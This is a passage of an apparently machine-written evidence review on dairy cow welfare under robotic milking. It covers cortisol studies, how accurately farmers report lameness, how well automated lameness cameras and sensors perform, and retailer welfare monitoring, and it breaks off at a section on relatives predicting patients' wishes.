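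In West Sussex, the researchers tested the saliva of ten cows six weeks before and six weeks after the switch and found no overall difference in cortisol. Among sound cows, cortisol fell from 0.127 to 0.055 micrograms per decilitre, while among lame cows it barely changed. Jerram and colleagues take the fall as a sign that sound cows adapted well. But before the switch, the sound cows had higher cortisol than the lame ones, the opposite of what one would expect if lameness is stressful. Dividing ten cows into smaller groups can easily produce odd patterns like this.

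Hair from 12 cows contained more cortisol six months after the switch to the robot than before it, but by ten months the level had fallen back. The six-month samples came from August, after weather hot enough to stress cattle. With no control herd and data from only one summer, the researchers could not separate the robot's effect from that of the heat.

Most earlier comparisons also found little difference. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues summarise studies of cortisol in milk and blood, heart rate, and stepping and kicking during milking, none of which found significant differences between robotic and conventional systems. Jerram and colleagues cite some exceptions, in which cows had higher cortisol in robot barns with partly forced traffic than in parlours. Those levels were still low compared with those of stressed cows, and restricted access to feed may have caused the difference.

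The same review reports that cows' hearts beat faster when they waited in a collecting yard than when they waited among the beds. Cows also seemed to adapt quickly when they changed systems, with steady heart rates and low levels of cortisol by-products in their dung. This suggests that the transition does not cause lasting stress, but it does not rule out stress in the first few days. The West Sussex farmer reported that many cows kicked the robots at first.

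A finding of no significant difference is not the same as a finding of no difference, particularly in small groups. Suppose that ten cows start with an average cortisol level of 0.10 and show no average change after the switch. If the changes in individual cows have a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is

±2.26 × 0.04 / √10, or about ±0.029.

The study could not rule out a rise or fall of nearly 30%. With 100 cows, the interval would shrink to about ±0.008, or 8%. An evaluator should decide beforehand how big a change would matter, and conclude that the systems are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The existing studies make it unlikely that robotic milking causes most cows severe stress, but they do not rule out a modest effect, or a strong one in the few cows that cope badly.

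The behaviour results are more favourable to the robot. In the German study, robot farms scored 35.4 for appropriate behaviour and conventional farms 29.6, a significant difference. On the most automated farms, cows also let the assessor come closer and seemed to be in a better emotional state. The assessor judged emotional state from body language, using 20 descriptive terms, and could presumably see how automated each farm was. Someone who expects robots to calm cows might rate the same herd more generously, so it would be better to have people score video clips that do not show the equipment.

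### How much a milking system can change

Nielsen and colleagues describe the main hazards in barns with individual beds, or cubicles, the most common housing for dairy cows in the EU. They are hard or thinly covered beds, badly sized or designed cubicles, rough or slippery floors, too little space, and too few beds for the herd. They also asked experts which features of a farm should prompt a welfare inspection. The experts chose five, in this order of importance:

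1. more than one cow per cubicle when the barn is fullest
2. less than 7 square metres of space per housed cow
3. cubicles that do not fit the cows
4. deaths on the farm, including emergency slaughter, above 8% a year
5. less than two months a year with access to pasture

A new milking system does not directly change the beds, the space or the pasture, and deaths result from conditions on the farm rather than from a piece of equipment. But buying a robot often leads to other changes. The Canadian herds grew from an average of 88.5 cows to 99.8 after adopting robots. With that growth, a barn with 90 cubicles would have gone from having enough beds to being about ten short, unless the farmer extended it. Farms that stop grazing when they install a robot then have the fifth feature on the list.

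Housing changes most on farms that previously tied their cows in stalls. Nielsen and colleagues find substantial evidence that permanent tethering harms welfare, because cows cannot move freely, groom themselves properly or mix with others. Cows have to be loose to walk to a robot, so installing one usually ends the tethering. They would gain the same freedom if the farmer untied them and built a milking parlour, so attributing this improvement to the robot relies on the wrong comparison.

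The milking system affects udder health more directly than other aspects of health, because it controls how often each cow is milked, how well her teats are cleaned, and whether bacteria pass from one cow to the next. But udder health also depends heavily on the farmer. Deng, Koop and colleagues (2019) studied Dutch robot farms and found better udder health where cows and robots were clean and teat disinfection was effective. Two farms with the same robot can therefore have very different rates of mastitis, and a trial on one would be weak evidence about the other.

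## What farmers report, and how accurate they are

Farmers see their cows every day and remember the herd before the robot arrived, so many researchers have asked them how the change went. Farmers describe their own work and spending first-hand, but their accounts of how the cows feel or how many are lame are proxy reports, and an evaluator needs to know how far to trust those reports.

### Work and costs

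Lage, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Farmers’ Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies*, surveyed American farms with at least seven milking robots. They contacted 55 farms, and 27 completed the questionnaire. The typical farm had 12 robots and had used them for a little over four years.

Farmers could choose several reasons for buying robots. The most common were lower labour costs (81%), better cow welfare (78%) and better herd performance (74%). However, they gave these reasons after the purchase, and they could choose welfare without giving up any other reason.

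Of the 23 farmers who answered a question about labour costs, 17 reported a fall, four no change and two a rise. The abstract gives the saving as over 21%, but only eight of the 23 reported a saving that large. However, 62% of farmers noticed higher energy use and 42% noticed higher water use. Half paid less than $1,000 a month to maintain each robot, while 13% paid more than $2,000.

About 46% of farmers said their employees still spent two to five hours a day fetching cows, and 27% said six hours or more. On a farm with 12 robots, five hours a day is 25 minutes per robot.

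Tse, Barkema and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of automatic milking systems on dairy cattle producers’ reports of milking*, surveyed 217 Canadian farms with milking robots, 41% of those they contacted. Farmers reported that milking work fell from an average of 5.2 to 2.0 hours a day, and the average number of employees from 2.5 to 2.0. They answered after switching to robots, so the earlier figures may rely on memory. But forgetting is unlikely to explain such a large drop, and American farms with milking robots also spend less on paid labour.

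### Farmers' own wellbeing

Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016), in *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, surveyed 228 farmers who had also worked with conventional milking. Nearly all (98%) said robots had reduced the physical strain of the job. Forty-eight percent said mental stress had fallen, while 32% said it had risen. Night alarms caused stress for 72% of the farmers, though most had few or none in a month. About half found it stressful to be on call around the clock.

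Farmers who had installed their robot that same year were more likely than the others to report less mental stress (71% against 46%). Newer robots may cause less trouble, or the relief may wear off with time. If it does wear off, a survey soon after installation will overstate the lasting benefit.

A farmer's state of mind may also be connected with the herd's health. King, Matson and DeVries (2021), in *Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms*, studied 28 robot farms in Ontario and found more stress and anxiety among farmers whose herds had more severe lameness. Lame cows could worry farmers, or stressed farmers might have less energy to look after their cows' feet.

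The result is fragile because severe lameness was rare. An observer scored about 30 cows on each farm and found, on average, fewer than one severe case per farm. The researchers also tested 15 possible predictors of stress and anxiety, which makes a chance finding more likely. The overall share of lame cows, which averaged 26.5%, was not linked to stress or anxiety. *Depression and anxiety symptoms in male and female farmers*, a Swiss study, found no association between farm characteristics and these symptoms, and describes the evidence from other rich countries as inconclusive.

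Among the 34 Ontario farmers who responded, 27% probably had an anxiety disorder, compared with 33% in a national survey of Canadian farmers, a difference of about two people in a group this small. The study also included no parlour farms, so it is very weak evidence that robots protect farmers' mental health.

### What farmers say about their cows

In the American survey, 93% of farmers said their cows seemed calmer with robots, and 52% thought the cows spent more time lying down. On health, 56% reported no difference, 37% an improvement and 7% a decline.

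Canadian farmers gave a similar account. *The Adoption of Automatic Milking Systems on Canadian Dairy Farms* (Tse, 2016) reports that they saw little effect on cow health, though most found health problems easier to detect. Yet they agreed strongly that robots had improved their cows' lives. DeVries, one of King's co-authors, gives their average score as 4.5 out of 5 in a set of slides.

Both answers could be true if the farmers were thinking of freedom or calmness rather than health. But they also gave 4.5 for the improvement in their own quality of life, and a farmer who now sleeps longer may judge everything on the farm more favorably. Dairy Herd Management's *Why Dairy Producers Say Robotic Milking is the Key to Quality of Life*, a trade-press report of a talk by DeVries, claims that letting cows choose when to be milked measurably improves their health, but the farmers' scores cannot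 support that claim.

Farmers are also describing the cows they still have, which leaves out those culled for failing to adapt. Eastridge (2018) reports in *Transitioning of Herds to Automatic Milking Systems* that Canadian farms culled about 2% of their cows for this reason, but the figure ranged from 0 to 40%.

The reports of calmer cows have some independent support. Wildridge, Thomson and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning from conventional to automatic milking*, recorded contact between farmers and cows on five Australian farms before and after the switch. According to Lage and colleagues, the cows became less fearful and let people come closer, although the farmers interacted with them less.

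The robots may not be the only reason cows seem calmer to farmers. About four in five of the American farms also built new barns, and some farmers considered a cow's behaviour when deciding which cows to move to the robots. In a parlour herd, people watch the cows while driving them to be milked, but in a robot herd they mostly see them resting or eating, so the cows could seem calmer without being agitated any less often.

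The American sample also has limits. Lage and colleagues found farms partly through Lely and DeLaval, which made all the robots in the survey, and 28 of the 55 farms did not complete it. If none of those 28 farmers had noticed calmer cows, the share who had would drop from 93% to 45%. Lage and colleagues add that farmers may overlook a robot's faults to justify an expensive purchase. The farmers did express reservations, though. Only 54% would recommend robots outright, and fewer than half agreed that robots had made their herds more profitable.

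### Checking farmers' beliefs against milk records

Changes in milk should be fairly easy for farmers to judge, because they are paid for milk and get regular test results. *Performance perception of Canadian dairy producers when transitioning to an automatic milking system* (Duplessis, Vasseur and colleagues, 2021) compared farmers' beliefs with milk records from just before the switch to automatic milking and about two years after it. Of the 80 farmers who believed that yield had risen, 29 were right, while yield had not clearly changed for 40 and had fallen for 11. Of the 41 who believed that the somatic cell count had fallen, 16 were right, while the count had not clearly changed for 19 and had risen for six.

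These figures somewhat understate the farmers' accuracy. The researchers treated any yield change between a loss of 417 kilograms and a gain of 929 kilograms per cow per year as no change. A farmer who reported an increase when yield had risen by 900 kilograms per cow, or about 10%, would therefore have been counted as wrong. But 11 farmers reported a rise when yield had fallen by at least 460 kilograms, which is harder to excuse.

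As a group, the farmers were right about whether milk yield had risen or fallen. It rose by an average of 534 kilograms in herds whose farmers reported an increase, and fell by 984 in the three herds whose farmers reported a decrease. A survey of many farmers can therefore be informative about changes in milk yield, even though any one farmer may be mistaken.

Farms that adopt robots may also stop collecting the records needed for such a check. A third of the farms Tse and colleagues surveyed were not in a milk recording scheme, and half of those had left after getting a robot. Duplessis and colleagues excluded 120 of the 217 farms because those farms lacked the necessary records.

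### Lame cows that farmers miss

Lameness is a harder test of farmers' reports because many farmers keep no record of it. In *Dairy Farmers’ Perceptions of and Actions in Relation to Lameness Management*, Sadiq, Ramanoon and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that most farmers were about a third as likely as trained people to detect lame cows.

One of these comparisons covered 237 Canadian herds. Trained scorers watched videos of 40 cows from each herd and found that 22.2% were lame on average, while the farmers' estimates averaged 9.0%. The two were weakly correlated (0.19, where 1 would mean that both ranked the herds in the same order), so a farmer's estimate gave little idea of whether a herd had more lameness than others.

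The scorers mostly chose cows in the first four months after calving, when the risk of lameness is higher, whereas the farmers estimated lameness in the whole herd. This could explain part of the gap between the averages, but probably not such a weak correlation.

Jensen, Oehm and colleagues (2022), in *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. Vets visited 765 farms in three regions and scored about 85,000 cows for lameness. The researchers divided each farmer's estimate of lameness by the vets' figure to get the share of lame cows the farmer was aware of. This share averaged 45% in the north, 30% in the south and 24% in the east.

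In the typical herd, 39% of cows were lame in the east and 23% in the north, but the typical farmer's estimate was 9.5% in both regions. Anyone who compared the regions by asking farmers would have missed the difference. Of the 58 farmers who said they had no lame cows, 12 had herds in which at least a quarter of the cows were lame.

### When the error differs between systems

In the Canadian study, the error in farmers' estimates of lameness depended heavily on the type of barn. It was largest in tiestalls, where each cow is tethered in her own place. Because farmers did not miss the same share of lame cows in every system, their estimates may not show which system had more lameness.

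| System | Farms | Scorers' figure divided by farmers' | Farmers' estimate if 20% of cows were lame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 25 | 1.6 | 12.5% |
| Parlour with loose housing | 112 | 1.8 | 11.1% |
| Tiestall | 100 | 4.1 | 4.9% |

If 20% of cows were actually lame in both types of herd, farmers would report about 12.5% in robot herds and 5% in tiestalls, so lameness would appear two and a half times as common in the robot herds. A farmer who moved from tiestalls to robots might also think lameness had risen even if it hadn't, because he could now see the cows walking around.

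The same error could hide a real benefit of robots. If 8% of cows were lame in a robot herd and 20% in a tiestall herd, farmers would report about 5% in both.

The distortion is much smaller when comparing robots with parlours, but the robot figure comes from only 25 farms. Almost all the parlour farmers looked for lameness as cows walked in to be milked, while robot farmers relied mainly on walking around the barn.

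Jensen and colleagues, however, found that farmers in southern Germany were aware of about as much lameness in tiestalls, the main housing on 63 of the farms there, as in barns with cubicles. Many tethered cows there graze for part of the year, so farmers see them walk. The vets also had to judge some tethered cows by how they stood. This misses some cases, so it may make those farmers look more observant than they were.

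An evaluator therefore cannot use the Canadian ratios to correct farmers' reports elsewhere. The ratios also cannot correct a single farmer's estimate, because farmers with the same kind of barn differ so much. To compare systems using farmers' reports, an evaluator has to measure the error on a sample of farms from each system.

### Which farmers notice more

Jensen and colleagues also looked for traits that distinguish observant farmers. According to their abstract, farmers who said seeing a cow in pain affects them were aware of fewer of their lame cows than farmers who disagreed or felt neutral. The evidence for this is weak, but if true, it would be worrying for anyone who relies on caring people as proxies.

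The researchers tested 21 factors in each of the three regions, 63 tests in total. Even if none of the factors mattered, about three tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average. To guard against this, they divided 0.05 by 21 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0024. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

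The p-values for the question about pain were 0.0073 in the north, 0.84 in the east and 0.63 in the south, so the link was not significant in any region after correction. The northern result also depends on only 17 farmers who disagreed or were neutral.

Farmers who were completely satisfied with their herd's health were aware of fewer lame cows. This link also failed the corrected test, though only narrowly in the east (0.0027). It is more believable than the link with pain because it appeared in all three regions, and a farmer who hasn't noticed the lame cows has less reason to be dissatisfied.

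Only two associations passed. In the east, farmers who culled more cows for lameness were aware of more of the lameness in their herds, and in the south, more extraverted farmers were aware of less. Both p-values were below 0.0001, so both associations would remain significant after correcting for all 63 tests. But the correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.26), and neither was significant in the other regions, so they would do little to identify reliable farmers.

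### Whether farmers and scorers mean the same thing by "lame"

Part of the gap may arise because farmers and trained scorers define lameness differently. Sadiq and colleagues report that farmers often keep the word "lame" for severe cases, while trained scorers also count cows with milder changes in gait. The German averages fit this explanation well, since the farmers' average estimate of 11.6% was close to the 11.4% of cows that vets classed as severely lame and far below the 29.7% they classed as lame.

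But the farmers' estimates did not closely match the vets' figures for severe lameness on individual farms, which suggests that farmers were not counting only the severe cases. Jensen and colleagues measured the match with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of figures agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 across the regions. This was better than the agreement on all lameness in the east and south, but no better in the north. The interviewers had also asked farmers to include any cow that did not walk soundly, which should have brought the farmers' definition of lameness closer to the vets'.

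Farmers can also apply their own definition inconsistently. Sadiq and colleagues cite a study in which farmers, vets and livestock drivers scored videos of cows, and the farmers agreed least with their own earlier scores. Trained scorers make mistakes too. The vets in the German study agreed only moderately when they scored the same cows, so some of the mismatch on individual farms may be their error.

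Sadiq and colleagues report that moderately lame cows already lie, stand and feed differently, and that early treatment helps cows recover. A farmer whose definition of lameness excludes these cows is less likely to treat them.

### What to ask farmers

Farmers can reliably report their working hours, wages and repair bills, and whether alarms wake them at night, because they experience these things directly and often have records to check. They are probably also good at noticing a sudden change in an individual cow, since they know how she usually behaves, but none of these surveys tested that.

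Farmers are much less reliable at judging how common a problem is across the herd. Like relatives who speak for a patient, they may know an animal well and still misjudge her condition, particularly if it worsens slowly.

Farmers also can't easily tell what caused a change. In the American survey, 62% thought lameness had become less common since they installed the robots. They may be right, but 85% used footbaths after the switch, and these could explain the improvement.

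Regular feedback may make farmers more accurate. Jensen and colleagues cite a project in which farmers became more aware of foot problems after experts repeatedly shared their findings with them. In the German data, however, farmers in herd health programmes were no more aware of lameness than other farmers.

To test a farmer's accuracy, an evaluator should ask which cows are lame rather than how many, and then have a trained person score the whole herd. Suppose 20 cows in a herd of 100 are lame, and the farmer names ten cows as lame, six of them correctly. Dividing the farmer's total by the true total, as in the German study, gives 50%. But the farmer has found only six of the 20 lame cows, a sensitivity of 30%, and has correctly cleared 76 of the 80 sound ones, a specificity of 95%. Comparing totals doesn't show that 14 lame cows are missing from the farmer's list for treatment.

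## Cameras and sensors that score welfare automatically

Farmers miss most of their lame cows, and few farms can afford a trained person to score the whole herd every week. A camera over a passage can film every cow after every milking, and companies now sell systems that turn the video into a lameness score. Lameness is a good test case for automated welfare scoring because researchers can check the score against a vet's opinion of how the cow walks and an examination of her feet.

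### From a walking cow to an alert

*Video-based Automatic Lameness Detection of Dairy Cows using Pose Estimation* (2024) describes the usual method. Software first finds parts of the cow's body in the video. It then calculates features of her gait, such as stride length or the arch of her back, from how those parts move. A model turns these features into a lameness grade. Developers train the model on cows that people have already scored, adjusting it until its grades match those scores, called labels, as closely as possible.

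The Belfast company CattleEye uses an ordinary surveillance camera above the exit from the milking parlour. *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system needs at least 40 frames over two seconds. It recognises each cow by her coat pattern and head shape and tracks points on her body. A neural network then converts the movement of these points into a score from 0 (good mobility) to 100 (very poor). The researchers divided this scale into the four grades that British scorers use and counted cows scoring 50 or more as lame.

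Someone has to choose the score above which a system calls a cow lame. A lower threshold catches more lame cows but also flags more sound ones. *Lameness Detection in Dairy Cows* (Van Nuffel, Zwertvaegher and colleagues, 2015) describes a research system that weighed each of a cow's legs as she stood in a milking robot. It detected every lame cow but correctly identified only 57.5% of the sound ones. StepMetrix, a walk-over system that went on sale in 2008, correctly identified 93.8% of sound cows at its commercial settings but only 22.2% of lame ones.

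### Lameness in the robot's own records

A milking robot already collects data that change when a cow goes lame. For *Classification of lameness in dairy cows using automatic milking system data* (2026), Mondini, Gislon and colleagues scored the gait and body condition of 323 cows on three Italian farms every two weeks for seven months. Severely lame cows gave less milk, were milked less often and took longer to milk. The researchers then trained a model on the robot data and the cows' characteristics to classify cows as sound, mildly lame or severely lame.

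The model's balanced accuracy was 92%. This figure averages the share of correct answers in each of the three groups, so a model that classified every cow as sound would score only 33%.

A result this good needs checking on new farms. The dataset held 42,569 robot records, or about 130 per cow. If records from one cow appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well partly by recognising that cow. Testing on cows or farms absent from the training data prevents this. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, cites a ten-farm study that combined robot data with other sensors and farm records. Its best model had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 78%, though it was built to detect mild lameness, which is harder to detect.

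Body condition and number of calvings were among the Italian model's most useful predictors. Thin cows and older cows are lame more often, so these measures improve the model's predictions, but they don't show that a particular cow is in pain. Such a model may be more likely to miss a young, well-fed cow with a sore foot.

### Testing the cameras

The main outside tests of CattleEye come from the University of Liverpool. In the first, by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, a vet scored the herds on three farms about once a week without seeing the camera's results. Across 6,040 pairs of scores, the vet's and the camera's matched 87% of the time on whether a cow was lame.

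Most of the cows were sound, which makes agreement easy. The vet called about 12% of cows lame and the camera about 14%. If both had picked cows at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 77% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.40. The researchers put more weight on Gwet's coefficient, which is more stable when a condition is rare. It was 0.83, or "almost perfect" on the scale they used. Because the two statistics differ so much on the same scores, sensitivity and specificity are easier to interpret.

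Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues later tested CattleEye on 11 British farms, using 40,116 pairs of scores (*Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system*). In the United States, Poudel, Shepley and Cramer compared scores from two commercial camera systems, which they call A and B, with a person's scores (*Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, 2026).

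| Study | Who or what scored the cows | Checked against | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | CattleEye | First vet's score | 51% | 90% |
| | Second vet | First vet's score | 51% | 92% |
| | CattleEye | Painful foot lesions | 52% | 81% |
| | First vet | Painful foot lesions | 29% | 89% |
| Siachos and colleagues | CattleEye | Severe foot lesions | 53% | 74% |
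| | Vets | Severe foot lesions | 60% | 78% |
| Poudel and colleagues | System A | Person's score | 47% | 79% |
| | System B | Person's score | 51% | 79% |

The cameras found about half of the affected cows in every comparison. CattleEye's apparent advantage over the vet in the first study depends on very few animals. Judging from the percentages, 21 of the 84 cows whose feet were examined had a painful lesion, and the camera flagged 11 of them while the vet flagged six. In the larger study, the vets did slightly better than the camera.

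Siachos and colleagues also found a possible use for daily scoring. Cows with severe lesions had higher scores than cows with milder ones, starting 23 days before the hoof trimmer saw them. This difference between group averages does not mean that the camera can identify each cow with severe lesions three weeks early.

High agreement can be misleading when a condition is rare, as severe lameness was in this herd. Poudel and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between the cameras and the person on which cows were severely lame, yet the systems found only 34% and 38% of those cows. Fewer than 3% of the herd was severely lame, so a camera that never flagged a cow would have agreed with the person about 97% of the time.

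Developers often report much better results than these. Hudson and colleagues list studies of ordinary video systems with accuracies from 80% to 100%. The developers who reported 100% tested their model under controlled conditions, on held-back parts of their own dataset.

### Working out how many cows are lame

Suppose 44 cows in a herd of 200 (22%) are lame. A camera with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 35 of the lame cows and misses nine. It also flags about 16 of the 156 sound cows. The second column below repeats the calculation for the same herd with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which is closer to the field test results.

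| 200 cows, 44 of them lame | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lame cows flagged | 35 | 22 |
| Lame cows missed | 9 | 22 |
| Sound cows flagged | 16 | 31 |
| Share of herd flagged | 25.4% | 26.6% |

Both cameras flag roughly a quarter of the herd, so the number of cows flagged would not show that the second camera misses half of the lame ones. Most of the cows the second camera flags are not lame.

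An evaluator who knows the camera's error rates can still work back to the true share of lame cows. The flagged share consists of the lame cows that the camera catches and the sound cows that it flags by mistake. Solving for the lame cows gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first camera this is (0.254 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.154 / 0.7, which is 22%.

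The formula also returns 22% for the second camera, but small errors in the assumed specificity change this estimate a lot because the divisor is only 0.3. If the evaluator believes that specificity is 78% when it is really 80%, the estimate drops to about 16%. Error rates measured on one farm may be wrong by more than two percentage points on another. Hudson and colleagues say that poor lighting, dirty coats and crowding make video systems less accurate.

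The formula can estimate only what the reference method measured. If researchers checked the camera against a vet's gait scores, the result estimates how many cows that vet would call lame, which may differ from the number with painful feet.

### The ceiling set by the labels

Human scorers agree with one another only moderately. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which kappa between pairs of observers ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. The average was 0.48 before training and 0.52 afterwards.

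A model trained on one vet's scores learns to reproduce that vet's judgement. In the first Liverpool study, the vet missed 15 of the 21 cows with painful lesions, so a model that matched the vet perfectly would have missed the same 15. Training on many people's scores helps if their mistakes are random, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but it does not help with cows that everyone misjudges. Van Nuffel and colleagues describe research in which some cows with sole ulcers shifted their weight while standing but did not look lame when they walked, so gait scoring would have mislabelled them however many people did it.

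Some studies use less reliable labels than a vet's. In *Early signs of lameness in dairy cows*, farm workers watched the cows at both daily milkings and recorded the visibly lame ones. The workers had attended hoof-trimming courses, but according to the study, their personal bias may have affected the results. Any lame cow they missed was recorded as sound, and a model trained on such records would learn to classify similar cows as sound.

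Researchers can also make their labels look more reliable by leaving out difficult cases. Van Nuffel and colleagues describe a study that kept only cows whose scores had stayed within one point over four consecutive assessments. The model then correctly classified 81% of cows as lame or sound, but a farm also has cows whose scores vary more.

Better labels are possible. *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* criticises the CattleEye tests because the vets saw each cow only briefly and could not replay the video. Its own assessors worked from side-view recordings. Repeated viewing should make scores more consistent, but someone still has to examine a cow's foot to find out whether it is painful.

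### Reading pain from a face

Labels for pain are harder to check because there is no equivalent of lifting the foot. Hudson and colleagues describe a system by Dhaliwal and colleagues that combined images of cows' faces with motion-sensor data to detect lameness. It was 99.55% accurate in a 21-day study of six Holsteins. If each cow stayed either lame or sound throughout the study, the model could have learned to recognize the lame cows by their faces without detecting anything in their expressions. Hudson and colleagues warn that such small, controlled studies are likely to overstate how well a system would work on a farm.

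Faunalytics' *AI Can Detect Cow Pain Better Than Humans* summarises a study that compared how well AI models and vets detect pain in bulls, and notes that pain scores can vary among observers. If the labels in such a study are observers' ratings, a model that outperforms vets has only matched other people's ratings more closely than the vets did.

Researchers can label images without relying on anyone's reading of the face by filming animals before and after a procedure that is certain to hurt, such as surgery, and labelling the images by time. But the model may learn to recognise the effects of a sedative or a change in the light instead of pain. Including animals that received the sedative without the surgery would expose that mistake.

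### Cameras on 46 dairy farms

The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is introducing AI monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its own-brand milk, according to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026). The system films cows indoors and tracks their mobility, body condition, lying time, feeding time and social interactions. DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026) says the behavioural measures feed into a "cow comfort score". In trials, farmers used the data to change individual cows' bedding, adjust feeding times so that cows spent less time standing, and redesign some stalls.

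M&S says that tests found the algorithm performed to the same standard as a trained welfare assessor. The Liverpool results broadly support this for lameness, but they also show that the standard is low, since one vet flagged only half of the cows that another vet called lame. The results cover mobility but do not cover the comfort score.

The comfort score needs its own test because cows that lie down longer usually seem more comfortable but may be lame. Hudson and colleagues cite a study of 1,319 cows in which severely lame cows on deep bedding lay down for 12.8 hours a day, compared with 11.2 hours for the others. If the score simply rewards longer lying, lameness could raise it. The cameras also record nothing while the cows are at pasture.

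### Robots among the pigs

Muyuan, China's largest pork producer, uses automated monitoring on a far larger scale. Its president, Gao Tong, said the company handles more than 80 million pigs a year and has 3.3 million smart devices on its farms (Lim, 2026, *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI*). The devices record body temperature, feeding and behaviour. Gao said they help staff detect illness before symptoms are visible, and that this has reduced deaths and antibiotic use. Checking that claim would require earlier records and control farms.

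Robots patrol six-storey pig buildings around the clock at a breeding centre in Zhengzhou to monitor the animals' health, according to Xinhua's *돈사 24시간 순찰 로봇...中 정저우 스마트 양돈 '혁신'* (2026). The robots' maker calls them "senior veterinarians", and an advocate who saw the system says it tracks health but not welfare, according to Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*.

Catching a fever early benefits the pig, but the advocate argues that the rest of its welfare goes unmeasured. The way Muyuan is developing its AI makes this plausible. Eastmoney's *智能兽医走进全球最大养猪场* (2026) describes the company's work with Alibaba Cloud to combine experienced vets' knowledge with AI, with health management as one of the main uses. A model that learns from vets who treat disease will learn to recognise disease, but it won't learn to recognise boredom or a desire for straw to root in unless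 someone labels those too.

### Why a management tool cannot certify a farm

A farmer who wants to find sore feet early can set a low alert threshold and put up with false alarms. If a supermarket judges farms by the same score, every alert may cost the farmer money. The farmer then has a reason to raise the threshold, send the worst walkers past the camera less often, or cull lame cows that would have recovered. Each of these would improve the score without making any cow's feet better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

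The score also distinguishes poorly between farms. A camera with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 26.6% of a herd in which 22% of cows are lame, and 21.5% of a herd in which 5% are. It would flag 20% of a herd with no lame cows. If a supermarket required fewer than 15% of a herd to be flagged, farmers could comply only by changing the camera's settings or which cows pass it.

Breeding could make the mobility score a target even if nobody manipulates it. AgriNews (2026) reports on a project that treats CattleEye's daily mobility data as a basis for future genetic selection. Choosing bulls whose daughters score well might produce cows with healthier feet, or cows that walk smoothly despite sore feet. The project also uses hoof trimmers' records, which could help breeders tell which is happening.

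M&S says independent vets will continue to visit its farms, which is the right safeguard if they assess the cows independently of the camera's scores. According to DairyReporter, the comfort score will support the vets' assessments. A vet who has already seen a good score may look less carefully for problems. In the first Liverpool study, the vet could not see the camera's scores. A certifier could copy this by having vets examine a random sample of cows before they look at the data.

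### What happens after an alert

An alert helps a cow only if someone then examines and treats her. *Effects of Increased Vigilance for Locomotion Disorders on Lameness and Production* (Gundelach, Schulz and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of prompt treatment on a German farm. A vet, rather than a camera, scored every cow each week for 41 weeks without knowing the cow's group. In one group of 99 cows, another vet examined any cow with an abnormal gait within five days and treated her. In the other group of 99, the farmer decided which cows to treat without seeing the scores.

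The share of lame cows fell from 50% to 14% in the promptly treated group and rose from 48% to 84% in the farmer's group. A new case lasted 3.7 weeks on average with prompt treatment and 10.4 weeks without it. Gundelach and colleagues attribute the improvement to shorter cases, since they found no convincing evidence that prompt treatment prevented new ones.

The trial probably overstates the benefit for a typical farm. Before it began, visiting vets pointed out lame cows to the farmer. They stopped doing this for the farmer's group, which may be why that group got so much worse. The other group also received more treatment, all of it from a skilled vet, so the trial cannot separate the effect of finding cows early from the effect of treating them well.

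Some evidence also supports cameras. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a Liverpool trial on one large British farm, where severe lameness was a quarter as common among cows monitored by CattleEye as among those monitored by people. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single farm, which may have unusually good staff or hoof trimmers.

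Daily scoring could partly make up for a camera's poor sensitivity. If a camera has a one in two chance of missing a lame cow each week, and each week's result is independent, the chance of missing her three weeks running is one in eight. But the camera may miss a cow every time if she walks normally on a sore foot.

False alarms are the other obstacle. On the 200-cow farm with the less accurate camera, staff would have to check 53 cows to find 22 lame ones. Hudson and colleagues warn that frequent false alerts can cause alarm fatigue and reduce farmers' trust in a system. Anyone evaluating the system should therefore record how many flagged cows someone examined, how soon, and whether the cows recovered.

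## Testing proxy methods on people who can answer

A vet can check a cow's lameness score by lifting her foot, but has no similar way to check what she would have wanted. The same problem arises with patients who have lost speech, though most of them could once answer. Researchers have run many tests in which they try a method for judging the wishes of people who cannot speak on people who still can. They hide the participants' answers from whoever is judging, then count the mistakes. For example, a husband might predict his wife's wishes while she can still write down her own.

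### How well relatives predict

When a patient can no longer decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative, to decide. In many countries the surrogate should make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate instead chooses what would be best for the patient.

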